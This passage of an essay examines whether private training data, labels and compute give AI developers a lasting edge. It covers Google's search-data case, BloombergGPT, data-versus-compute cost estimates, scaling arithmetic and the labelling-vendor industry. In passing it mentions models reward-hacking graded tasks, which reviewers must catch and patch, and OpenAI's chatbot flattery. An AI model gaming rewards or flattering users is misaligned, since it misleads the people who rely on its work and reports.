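Bing is also a poor stand-in for a newcomer because it already has much of the benefit that search data brings. On the same estimates, a term's first 5,000 searches raise the click rate by 6.1 points, so a search engine starting from nothing could gain several times as much from Google's records as Bing would. Rare searches widen this difference. More than 38.7% of Bing's searches were for terms that people entered fewer than 100 times in a year, and a small search engine might see such a term once or never.

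A US court has given the data more weight than the simulation does. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had kept its search monopoly unlawfully, and in September 2025 he ordered it to share some of its search data with rivals. According to Fortune (2025), Mehta thought the size of Google's index of web pages gave it a key advantage over small search engines and AI companies such as OpenAI. He expected sharing to "narrow the scale gap created by Google's exclusive distribution agreements" and the resulting gap in quality.

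Rivals have had to wait for the data. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) says that, to qualify, a company must meet security standards, accept regular audits, show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to national security. A technical committee must also be in place before any data is shared, and according to the May report, nobody was expected to receive data before late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027. In August the two sides were still discussing terms for the committee's staff, according to a joint report (US Department of Justice, 2026).

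Google asked Mehta to suspend the order while it appealed. It feared exposing trade secrets that it could not get back if it won, according to Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). Mehta refused in May because no sharing was close enough to cause harm yet. The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any rival gets access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). The department and a group of states have also appealed. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the appeals as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

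Similarly, in July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to share anonymised data on rankings, queries, clicks and views with other search engines from January 2027 (Davison, *Europe requires Google to share data*, 2026). By the end of September Google had asked an EU court to suspend the order, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

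The US government sued in 2020, so rivals will have waited about six years even if the sharing goes ahead on the earliest schedule. Labels that come from a dominant product can evidently stay exclusive for a long time, though it is not yet clear how much they are worth.

### What happened to BloombergGPT

Search data is constantly renewed, but many companies' data is more like an archive. Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, had been collecting financial documents for decades when it decided to train its own language model. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting model, which had 50 billion parameters. Its training collection combined 363 billion tokens of financial text with 345 billion tokens of general text, and training took about 1.3 million hours of graphics-chip time.

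The financial text was mostly unlabelled, so BloombergGPT is a test of private data in general more than of private labels. Much of that data was also not very private, since nearly 300 billion of the financial tokens came from web pages that Bloomberg had selected and crawled. Text written by Bloomberg came to about 5 billion tokens, less than 1% of the whole collection.

At first the specialised data seemed to help. On ConvFinQA, a test of questions about the figures in company reports, BloombergGPT answered 43% correctly. The best of the three open general models in the comparison got 36%, despite having more than three times as many parameters. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the BloombergGPT paper came out. Li, Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4 that spring for *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), and it answered about 76%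 of the same questions correctly with no special training in finance.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training data, so it isn't possible to say how much of the gap came from compute, human feedback or financial text on the web. Whatever the mixture, general model training had overtaken a specialised collection that took years to build. Bloomberg could have trained a stronger base model on its archive, and presumably would have gained something, but it would have needed to do so again every time the general models improved.

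Wharton business school professor Kartik Hosanagar cites BloombergGPT as a warning. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of his talk, he thinks general models improve too quickly for a one-time advantage from training on private data to last. A lasting advantage can come from a product whose users' actions keep producing signals that improve it. An established company's big dataset is therefore an asset only if it keeps improving the product, and investors should judge that feedback loop rather than the model's current performance, which others can easily copy.

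This fits the difference between a stock of data and a source of it, but Hosanagar's favourite kind of loop weakens the conclusion. That loop needs no people, as in programming, where code either passes its tests or fails and the model can learn from the result immediately. Such a loop improves a model very quickly, but a rival with good tests and enough compute can run one too, because it doesn't need customers. It therefore protects a firm less than feedback that only the firm's own users can provide.

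### Which premises hold, and for which labels

The argument fails for ordinary photo tags because they aren't expensive and newcomers can get an equivalent. ImageNet was free, relabelling it cost about as much as a small car, and captions from the web later served much of the same purpose. Labels are still expensive for pictures that only a specialist can read, but hospitals are at least as likely to hold those pictures as large AI firms are.

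Developers need written answers and preference data, and good examples are expensive. But a large firm's existing stock is a weak barrier, because a newcomer can commission its own and preference data quickly goes out of date. Graded tasks cost even more, so the premise about cost is strongest there. The leader's advantage is that it can pay for new tasks year after year, which any rival with enough money can also do.

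The premises about ownership and access hold best for labels that come from a product's users. Nobody could buy Google's click data, and it took a lawsuit to get even a promise of access. But even with such labels, it is doubtful that owning them keeps a company ahead. If Allcott and colleagues are right, Google would keep nearly all its customers after giving the data to Bing. A chatbot company with a similar store of users' reactions might be in a stronger position, since its models are still improving quickly and its customers may notice the difference. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on chatbots, and OpenAI's trouble with flattery suggests that more reactions don't necessarily make a better chatbot.

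## What labelled data and computing power each cost

Whether labels look expensive depends on how much a developer spends on compute, its other large purchase. Published comparisons of the two differ enormously. At one extreme, writing the text that trained the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would cost 6,000 times as much as its training run. At the other, a $1 billion budget for graded tasks is about a twentieth of what one lab spends on research compute each year. Both can be right because the estimates cover different things.

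### The price of a training run

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated the cost of the final training runs of 41 leading models up to the end of 2023. Because chips keep some of their value after a run, the estimates include only the value lost during it, plus electricity. By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million. Costs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which implied a run costing about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

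Other methods produce very different cost estimates for the same models. The chips that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, twenty times the cost of the run. Pricing the runs at cloud rental rates gave figures about twice as high on average. For four models, Cottier and colleagues also counted experiments and research staff pay. Staff made up 29–49% of the total, computing hardware 47–64%, and energy 2–6%. Their breakdown does not list data as a separate cost.

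### Labelling revenue against final runs

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated the combined 2024 revenue of the main labelling companies, such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. It was about 3.1 times the estimated compute cost of the final training runs of six top models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

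The revenue in that ratio includes everything the vendors sold in a year, to any customer, for models that succeeded and models that nobody released. The compute covers only one run for each of six models, and Zhu and Kang say they left out earlier research and the building of data centres. These differences overstate the cost of labelling relative to compute, but vendor revenue also excludes the labelling that labs do with their own staff, which understates it.

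Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 9.6% to 22.6% of research compute at OpenAI and MiniMax. If the same range holds for Zhu and Kang's six developers, labelling cost them about 30% to 70% as much as all their research compute. That is still a lot of money, but less than they spent on compute.

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. The 88-fold figure can hardly describe the industry's total, because Scale AI, which had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, was already a large company the year before. It may be an average of the vendors' separate growth rates, since Zhu and Kang attribute most of the growth to Mercor, whose annualised revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million.

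They add two cases where the developers published the amount of data and the compute cost:

- MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about 140,000 samples and $500,000 of compute for reinforcement learning. At an assumed $100 a sample, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times the compute.
- SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, used about 600 samples and $360 of compute. At the same assumed price, the data would cost $60,000, or about 167 times the compute.

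Zhu and Kang point out that data would still cost more than computing power if their price of $100 a sample were ten times too high. The price at which the two would cost the same is lower still, at about $3.60 a sample for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. But $100 is the price of having a person write each sample from scratch, and they don't know whether anyone paid it. A developer that took its problems from public collections, or its answers from another model, may have paid close to nothing.

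The compute figures are also small because each project adapted an existing model whose pretraining was already paid for. The hypothetical $14 million for labels is about a tenth of what MiniMax spent on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures.

### What it would cost to write the web again

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated the cost of paying people to write all of a model's training text from scratch. They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute, with no time to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion, and a 70,000-word novel about $150.

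They did this for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and compared the results with training costs calculated by Cottier and colleagues' method. For every model, the text cost at least ten times as much as the training. It cost 300 times as much for GPT-4 and, as mentioned above, 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3, partly because DeepSeek's run was so cheap. The text costs are deliberately low estimates. The method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing.

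Kandpal and Raffel estimate what it would cost to pay the people who wrote the training text, and argue that developers have a moral obligation to do so. Hardly any developer does, because most of the text comes free from the web. The estimate belongs in this comparison because people quote it as proof that data costs more than compute, but that is true only if you count these unpaid costs. It is also mostly about unlabelled text, so it has little bearing on the price of labels.

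### What labs spend in a year

Budgets are a better guide to what a competitor would have to spend. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. In the Epoch AI study of graded tasks, Barber and Denain compared this with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026. They concluded that spending on compute would far exceed spending on environments, even after allowing for Anthropic's smaller size.

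Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, so $1 billion spent on environments would have been about a quarter of that. But Anthropic's compute spending has since grown rapidly. Josh You (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

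That figure appears to include serving customers as well as research. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, describes the same expense category as the data centre capacity that runs Claude, and compares it with revenue. Epoch AI estimates that about 40% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went on serving customers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks OpenAI's share is now closer to half, if not higher. If 50% to 60% of Anthropic's compute spending still goes on research, its research compute cost $5 billion to $6 billion in that quarter. Spending $1 billion a year on environments would then equal 4% or 5% of its research compute spending, though Anthropic may well be spending more on environments than it discussed in 2025.

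In October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a US company must publish before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, but gives no separate figure for data. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending doesn't have one either. After research compute and serving, it leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else, which presumably includes data purchases. If so, Anthropic spent less on data than on research compute that year, and probably much less, since the $2.9 billion also covered salaries.

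Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, is one of the few AI developers whose accounts show both costs. It spent about 6% or 7% of its research and development budget on data annotation and about 70% on compute, according to Nuefunnel's *The Numbers OpenAI Won't Show You*, a blog post on the company's prospectus. That is roughly $1 on annotation for every $10 to $12 on compute. The blogger found the annotation share surprisingly low and suspected that Z.ai used either model-written data or cheap labour in China. Either would make Z.ai a poor guide to what an American lab pays.

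| Comparison | What counts as data | What counts as compute | Data cost ÷ compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and Raffel | Wages to rewrite all the training text | One model's training run | 10 to 6,000 |
| Zhu and Kang, MiniMax-M1 | 140,000 samples at an assumed $100 | The reinforcement learning stage | 28 |
| Zhu and Kang, industry in 2024 | Labelling companies' revenue for a year | Final runs of six models | 3.1 |
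| Nuefunnel, Z.ai | Annotation expense | Compute within research expense | About 0.1 |
| Barber and Denain | Anthropic's reported plan for environments | OpenAI's projected research compute for 2026 | About 0.05 |

The ratios are lower when the compute figure covers a year of research instead of a single run, and when the data figure counts what somebody pays instead of what the data would cost. The last two rows are the most useful for a newcomer deciding how much money to raise, although neither fully describes a leading lab.

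Labelling is nonetheless a large industry. Depue, in *A Stargate for Data*, puts spending across all vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, excluding labs' in-house work. Anthropic alone spent more than that on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. Depue expects data spending to pass $100 billion a year by 2030, because labs are running out of free text and of hard problems with checkable answers, and will have to license or commission more of both. The forecast depends on models continuing to need as much data as they have over the past decade. Depue thinks that is the safest assumption, but a method that needed far fewer examples would make it wrong.

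### Why expensive compute makes cheap tasks wasteful

Data can matter a great deal even when a lab spends little on it, because its quality determines how much the lab gets out of its compute. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) calculate how much compute a lab uses on each graded task. They run Mechanize, a start-up that builds RL environments.

They began with the length of one attempt. A model working on a typical software repair task wrote about 20,000 tokens, but on the newest training tasks it was already writing about 100,000, and lengths were growing fivefold a year. So they expected 500,000 tokens per attempt within a year. They took 64 attempts per task from the training of DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model, and a price of $15 per million tokens from what xAI charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model. One pass over one task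 then costs

500,000 tokens × 64 attempts × $15 per million tokens = $480.

Labs use a task in several experiments as well as in the final run. If a lab uses a task five times, the compute costs $2,400 per task. In August 2025, when attempts used 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gave $480, which is why Erdil and colleagues thought it was already inefficient to pay much less than $500 for a task.

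Suppose a lab can buy tasks for $100 each, half of which are useful, or for $1,000 each, 90% of which are useful. (The shares are invented for illustration.) Each task then uses $2,400 of compute, whether or not it is useful. A useful cheap task costs ($100 + $2,400) ÷ 0.5, or $5,000, while a useful expensive one costs ($1,000 + $2,400) ÷ 0.9, or about $3,800. If compute were only $100 a task, the cheap tasks would cost much less, at $400 per useful task against about $1,200.

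The calculation's weakest assumption is the $15 per million tokens, which is a selling price and higher than the lab's own cost. Patel thinks Anthropic's margin on serving its Fable model is probably above 80% this year. With an 80% margin on Grok 4, compute would cost $3 per million tokens, and its total cost would fall from $2,400 to $480. The cheap tasks in the example would then cost less per useful task, at $1,160 against about $1,640. Erdil and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that the selling price is the right one to use, because a lab could have sold the same chip time to customers. That argument holds when customers want more than the chips can supply, but it is less convincing when some chips would otherwise sit idle.

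Long contracts also make labs pay for idle chips. Tully reports that Anthropic has signed about $630 billion of infrastructure deals and must pay about 70% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. A lab in that position cannot save money by training less, so it has good reason to find tasks worth training on.

Mechanize gains if labs accept this argument, and its post ends by recruiting engineers to build such tasks. In August 2025 it predicted that labs would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Barber and Denain's interviewees later quoted lower prices, mostly $200 to $2,000, though these were still well above what a lab pays for an ordinary label. Mechanize's reasoning about waste seems sound to me as arithmetic for any buyer that knows its own compute cost, but the exact price it recommends is much less well supported.

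### How far compute can replace data

Economists call two inputs complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. Erdil and colleagues say that data and compute are complements, and an equation from pretraining shows how strong the effect can be. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published it in 2022, after training several hundred language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. It takes its usual name from Chinchilla, the model they built with it:

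L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of training text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The A term shrinks only when the model gets bigger, and the B term only when it is trained on more text, so model size and training text can't fully substitute for each other.

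Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, N, times the number of training tokens, D, because the model uses every parameter to process each token. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when αA / N^α = βB / D^β. At that point, the limited number of parameters accounts for 45% of the removable loss and the limited amount of text for 55%.

If a rival had unlimited parameters, the 45% would disappear, and its text term could grow from 55% to 100% of the leader's total, a factor of 1.82, before it did worse than the leader. Because that term falls only with the 0.28 power of D, the rival could match the leader with 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less text. With only a tenth of the leader's text, it could not match the leader however much it spent on a larger model.

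The cost of making up for missing text rises slowly at first and then very steeply:

| Text, relative to the leader's | Parameters needed for the same loss | Training compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1× | 1× |
| One half | 2.4× | 1.2× |
| One quarter | 12× | 3.1× |
| One eighth | About 12,000× | About 1,500× |
| One tenth | Impossible | Impossible |

A firm with half the leader's text can catch up by using about a fifth more training compute, but its model will be bigger and cost more to run. A firm with an eighth of the leader's text has no practical way to catch up. Text can't fully replace model size either, since even unlimited text would cut the parameters needed by only about tenfold.

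These numbers come from unlabelled text and from models much smaller than today's. They also rest on the assumption that every token is equally useful, whereas a rival that chooses its text better can get better results from less of it. Graded tasks may well trade off against compute at a different rate. But the general pattern is likely to carry over, since a model learns very little from extra attempts at a task it has already mastered, however many chips the lab has. A rich rival can therefore make up for a moderate shortage of data by buying more compute, but not for a very large one unless it has another source of data.

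### Why a large bill does not protect a leader

These costs do little to set apart firms that can raise money. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $433 million in 2023, and it now spends that much about every four days. Investors funded the increase, including $65 billion in one round in May 2026, according to Tully. Chip makers will also sell to other well-funded firms. Depue calls compute a commodity for this reason, although he expects data to set labs apart as they collect more of it privately.

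A newcomer also needs to match only the leader's current spending on useful data and training, because old graded tasks stop being useful and the results of old experiments become known. That is still a lot of money, but far less than the leader has spent to date.

Web text is the clearest example of an expensive input that gives no developer a lead. Writing the text used to train a large model would cost billions of dollars, more than any other input, but rivals can collect most of the same text. If courts or lawmakers made developers pay for it at Kandpal and Raffel's rates, the bill would exceed the annual revenue of three of the ten companies they examined. Web text would then favour the richest firms.

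Computing power also costs more when supply is short. About $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill came from short-term commitments, at prices well above those for similar capacity under multi-year agreements, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's filing. A firm that reserved its chips early pays less for the same training than one that buys late, until the shortage ends or its contracts expire.

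## Labelling companies and what they sell

Developers without labelled data can buy it from labelling companies, which recruit people to write answers, compare outputs and build graded tasks. These companies will sell to almost any developer that can pay. If a newcomer can order the same data as a leader, the leader's advantage from that data lasts only until the newcomer's order is delivered. How closely a newcomer can match the leader's data this way depends on what the companies deliver and how much of the work is left to the buyer.

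### How a purchase works

A buyer usually starts by testing its model for weaknesses. If the model misreads balance sheets, for example, the buyer specifies data that might fix the problem and then looks for a vendor. Lambert bought preference data while he was at the AI company Hugging Face, and he described the process in *Futures of the data foundry business model*, a post on his newsletter Interconnects from around the release of Llama 3.1 in 2024. Vendors courted well-known buyers and gave discounts on first batches, while a new buyer could struggle to get data quickly. Anyone who wanted maths or code had to book weeks ahead. Contracts often barred buyers from publishing the data, and Lambert had heard of vendors that delivered only after a customer threatened legal action.

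The vendor then recruits people. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a former content marketer it calls Katya. An AI interviewer asked her about her CV over video. Some weeks later the labelling company Mercor offered her work if she signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week.

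Buyer and vendor also agree on guidelines, which are often long documents full of corner cases. Graded work needs a rubric for each task. For the question about a cat that has stopped eating, a rubric might give points for asking when it last ate and for telling the owner to see a vet within a day, and deduct points for suggesting human painkillers.

On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. A task took hours, and reviewers then checked the work. Managers called the buyer "the client" and never named it. Mercor paused the project two days after Katya started and soon cancelled it. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. A buyer can evidently drop several hundred people within days, which it could hardly do with its own staff.

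Coding tasks take fewer people to make. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe how the public collection SWE-rebench turns old software repairs into tasks. Its pipeline took 450,000 proposed code changes from the code-sharing site GitHub and selected those that addressed well-described problems and came with tests. A language model wrote the installation instructions. The pipeline then ran the tests before and after each repair, and kept a task only if at least one test failed beforehand, every failing test passed afterwards, and the repair broke nothing that had worked. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original changes.

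When people judge the answers, the vendor compares their judgements. Snorkel AI, which Stanford researchers founded in 2019, uses disagreements between reviewers to find and improve bad rubrics. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*, when two reviewers score the same answer differently, the criteria are usually inconsistent. Checking that contractors do the work themselves is harder. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted to know how a vendor could be sure that contractors weren't "just using LLMs".

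Data then arrives in weekly batches. Lambert's order at Hugging Face ran for six weeks, with the first weeks set aside for calibration. He hoped the model would improve by week four or five, but it didn't improve much. The team was buying human preference data for the first time and couldn't yet train on it well, but the contract kept running, so the team kept collecting comparisons of outputs from models it had little confidence in. He thinks developers probably waste millions of dollars' worth of such data as a normal cost of business.

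More experienced buyers test the data they buy. Developers in China now train with and without each vendor's data and permanently drop vendors whose data doesn't help, according to Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026). The same article gives an example of why buyers have reason to be suspicious. A 5-million-yuan order was subcontracted repeatedly until the price was only 1.5 to 3 yuan (20 to 45 US cents) an item. The first 5% of the items were carefully made and the other 95% were padding.

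To deal with reward hacking in graded tasks, someone has to read the attempts that scored well, close any loopholes they reveal and let the model try again. An environment founder told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations". Tasks that passed earlier checks can still be faulty. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software repair tasks, after it examined 138 of them and found substantial problems in 59.4%, according to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry.

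### From tags to simulated workplaces

The early industry sold cheap labels in bulk. Researchers could run labelling jobs themselves on Mechanical Turk or pay companies such as Scale AI and Australia's Appen to manage the workers. Scale recruited widely for its labelling platform, Remotasks. When developers wanted people to compare chatbot answers, they needed workers who could do more than quickly spot a bicycle. *Feeding the machine*, a history of the trade, describes Surge AI's smaller platform, which had tighter checks and paid around $30 an hour.

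Training on people's preferences made models sound better but didn't reliably make them good at a job. Code came with tests that a model could practise against, but there were no such tests for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI developers therefore paid professionals to describe in detail what good work looks like, which is why Katya's project spent so much time on criteria.

Lambert observed in 2024 that models had become more reliable than people at writing answers to all but the most niche requests, so leading developers were buying fewer human-written answers. Thomas Scialom, who led post-training on Meta's Llama models, said he would spend his whole data budget on people's preferences between answers. Lambert made an exception for new and difficult fields, where people could still complete tasks that models could not. Most of the growth since then has come from those fields.

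The newest product is the reinforcement learning environment. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing all started by supplying people and now sell environments too, and that in July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, an environment start-up that Mercor's chief executive had backed. Snorkel used to sell software that helped customers label their own data, but it switched to selling finished datasets last year. Surge has also changed its products with each new training method, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*.

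Prices have risen with the difficulty of the work. Relabelling ImageNet cost about two cents a picture. Barber and Denain heard that a graded task costs $200 to $2,000, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times as much. A few complex software tasks cost $20,000. In China, sellers ask 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $450) for a record of a real user working through a task, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a complicated job. According to 硅星人, the founder of a profitable app asked a friend at DeepSeek where the technology was heading, and the friend's advice was to stop making products and sell data.

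The simulated software costs extra. Developers pay about $20,000 for a copy of a simple website, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT Agent, implying a total of several million dollars. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a good copy of Slack, the office messaging program, at about $300,000. That adds $600 to the price of each task if a lab builds 500 tasks on the copy, and $3,000 if it builds only 100. A large buyer therefore pays less per task than a small one, unless the vendor spreads the cost by selling the same copy to several customers.

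Environments also last longer than tasks. Kourabi and Patel say that labs buy the website copies once and reuse them for later models. Hundreds of working copies would therefore keep some of their value for a lab, although at $20,000 each they would not be very expensive for a competitor to match. Many copies never work well. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that everyone has a model write "a buggy website which isn't useful".

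### Building it in-house

Labs can also do all this themselves, and one founder told Barber and Denain that labs had been doing substantially more of it lately. OpenAI is building its own human data team, with an internal platform for contractors called Feather, and xAI has hired its own "AI tutors" since it launched. In-house work keeps a lab's training priorities confidential and works well for subjects that its staff know better than any contractor, such as AI research. It also saves the vendor's margin. If a vendor keeps a third of what it charges, a lab that spends $100 million a year could save up to $33 million, minus the cost of doing its own recruiting and checking.

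Vendors survive because they can staff a large project faster than a lab can hire. Chinese labs have relied on them less. Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026, reports that they found outside data "relatively poor quality" (quoted in a blog digest by bayesiansapien, 2026). Their researchers spent a good deal of time making training environments instead. This suggests that a developer can get close to the frontier without a strong data industry nearby if it devotes enough of its researchers' time to this work.

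### What the labelling companies earn

Revenue figures for these companies are easy to misread. Most are gross, meaning they include the money the company passes on to its contractors. Many are also run rates, which multiply a recent month's revenue by twelve. For a fast-growing company, a run rate is well above its revenue in any actual year.

Mercor shows how large both effects can be. The Information saw financial documents showing gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for 2025. Yet in September 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a run rate above $450 million. By June 2026 the run rate was $2 billion, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report. That is about $167 million a month, compared with an average of $102 million a month in the first half. If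 monthly revenue stayed at June's level for the rest of the year, Mercor's 2026 total would be about $1.6 billion.

Contractors receive about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue. Its gross margin, the share left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor therefore kept about $200 million of the $614 million, from which it still had to pay its own staff and computing bills. Counting revenue before deducting contractors' pay is common, according to remarks in TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*, and Surge and Scale do it too.

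| Company | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | $1.4 billion | Revenue in 2025 | Moreau |
| Mercor | $614 million | Gross revenue, first half of 2026 | The Information |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion | Gross run rate for AI training, 2026 | The Information |
| Snorkel | $375 million | Run rate, September 2026 | Deutscher |
| Scale | $870 million | Revenue in 2024 | *Feeding the machine* |

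Revenue estimates for Surge and Scale are shaky because both companies are private. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, puts Surge's 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion, but Kourabi and Patel believed in January that its annual rate was closer to $1 billion. They also put Scale's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, rather than the usual estimate of $870 million. Palazzolo and Weinberg, in *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI*, reported that Surge had overtaken Scale, but if the higher figure for Scale is right, it probably hadn't yet. The reports agree that Surge grew without outside investors, while Scale had raised $1.5 billion and made no profit in 2024, according to TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI* (2025).

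Handshake's figure may be the most informative, because it shows how quickly a company that already had access to educated people could get into the business. Handshake began 12 years ago as a job site for college graduates and only recently started selling AI training data. According to The Information, the run rate of that business went from between $5 million and $10 million to nearly $1 billion in a year. Z Finance reports that Handshake now employs about 800 experts full-time.

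### When Meta bought half of Scale

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Scale's customers included Meta's direct rivals. A labelling company knows what each customer orders, so it knows roughly which weaknesses the customer wants to fix in its next model. The advocacy group ARI's white paper *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025) warned that such suppliers might give competitors access to valuable data and intellectual property.

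OpenAI stopped using Scale over the conflict of interest, and Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave too. Buteau concludes from this in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* that "neutrality is now part of the product". Kourabi and Patel wrote that by January 2026 several labs had mostly stopped giving Scale work, although it still had some data contracts. They also counted more than 35 new companies selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers.

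Customers were already moving towards Surge and others before the deal, and Scale also lost senior people to Meta, so we can't tell from the loss of customers how much neutrality alone mattered. The speed at which they left still suggests that ownership mattered. But the same labs evidently accept a supplier that works for their rivals as long as no rival owns it. Mercor, for example, has told investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

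The episode also suggests that Scale had little lasting advantage. Scale had been one of the industry's largest suppliers, but after Meta took a stake in it, Meta's rivals replaced it within months. Leaving would have been much harder if Scale had controlled something scarce, such as the only people able to do the work, but its contractors were free to sign up with other firms.

A neutral supplier can also leak data. On March 30, 2026, a hacking group said it had stolen 4 terabytes of data from Mercor, and the data was soon offered for sale at $1 million, according to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day at the time. It is not publicly known how much of the stolen material was training data, but some of it was personal information about contractors. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days and had not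 resumed them by July, but Mercor's revenue still grew rapidly.

### Selling to Chinese developers

Forbes reported on August 5, 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American labelling companies. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes got the estimate from two entrepreneurs in the industry, who said it came from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate covers labelling in general and does not give a separate figure for environments. In November the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine vendors, including Mercor, Surge, Turing and Invisible, to Chinese labs' work, though the type of work and the strength of the evidence varied by vendor.

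The $500 million estimate may be too high. Z Finance puts China's entire budget for advanced training data at no more than about 2 billion yuan, or roughly $300 million. Both estimates can be right only if much of the American work is simpler. The known sales of individual vendors are smaller. AfterQuery, one of the newer vendors, gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue, at most about $12 million, from Chinese labs.

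In December, the founders of Micro1 and Scale publicly attacked Mercor for selling to China, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian account of a Forbes story. Both companies compete with Mercor, and Scale has sued it over trade secrets, so neither critic is disinterested. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that it has Chinese customers but said they bring in less than 1% of revenue, and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese model developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

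Hardly any American law restricts these sales. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) argues that the government should ban direct sales to listed Chinese developers by extending the rules that already stop firms from selling Americans' personal data in bulk to China. Selling data to the public or giving it away would remain legal.

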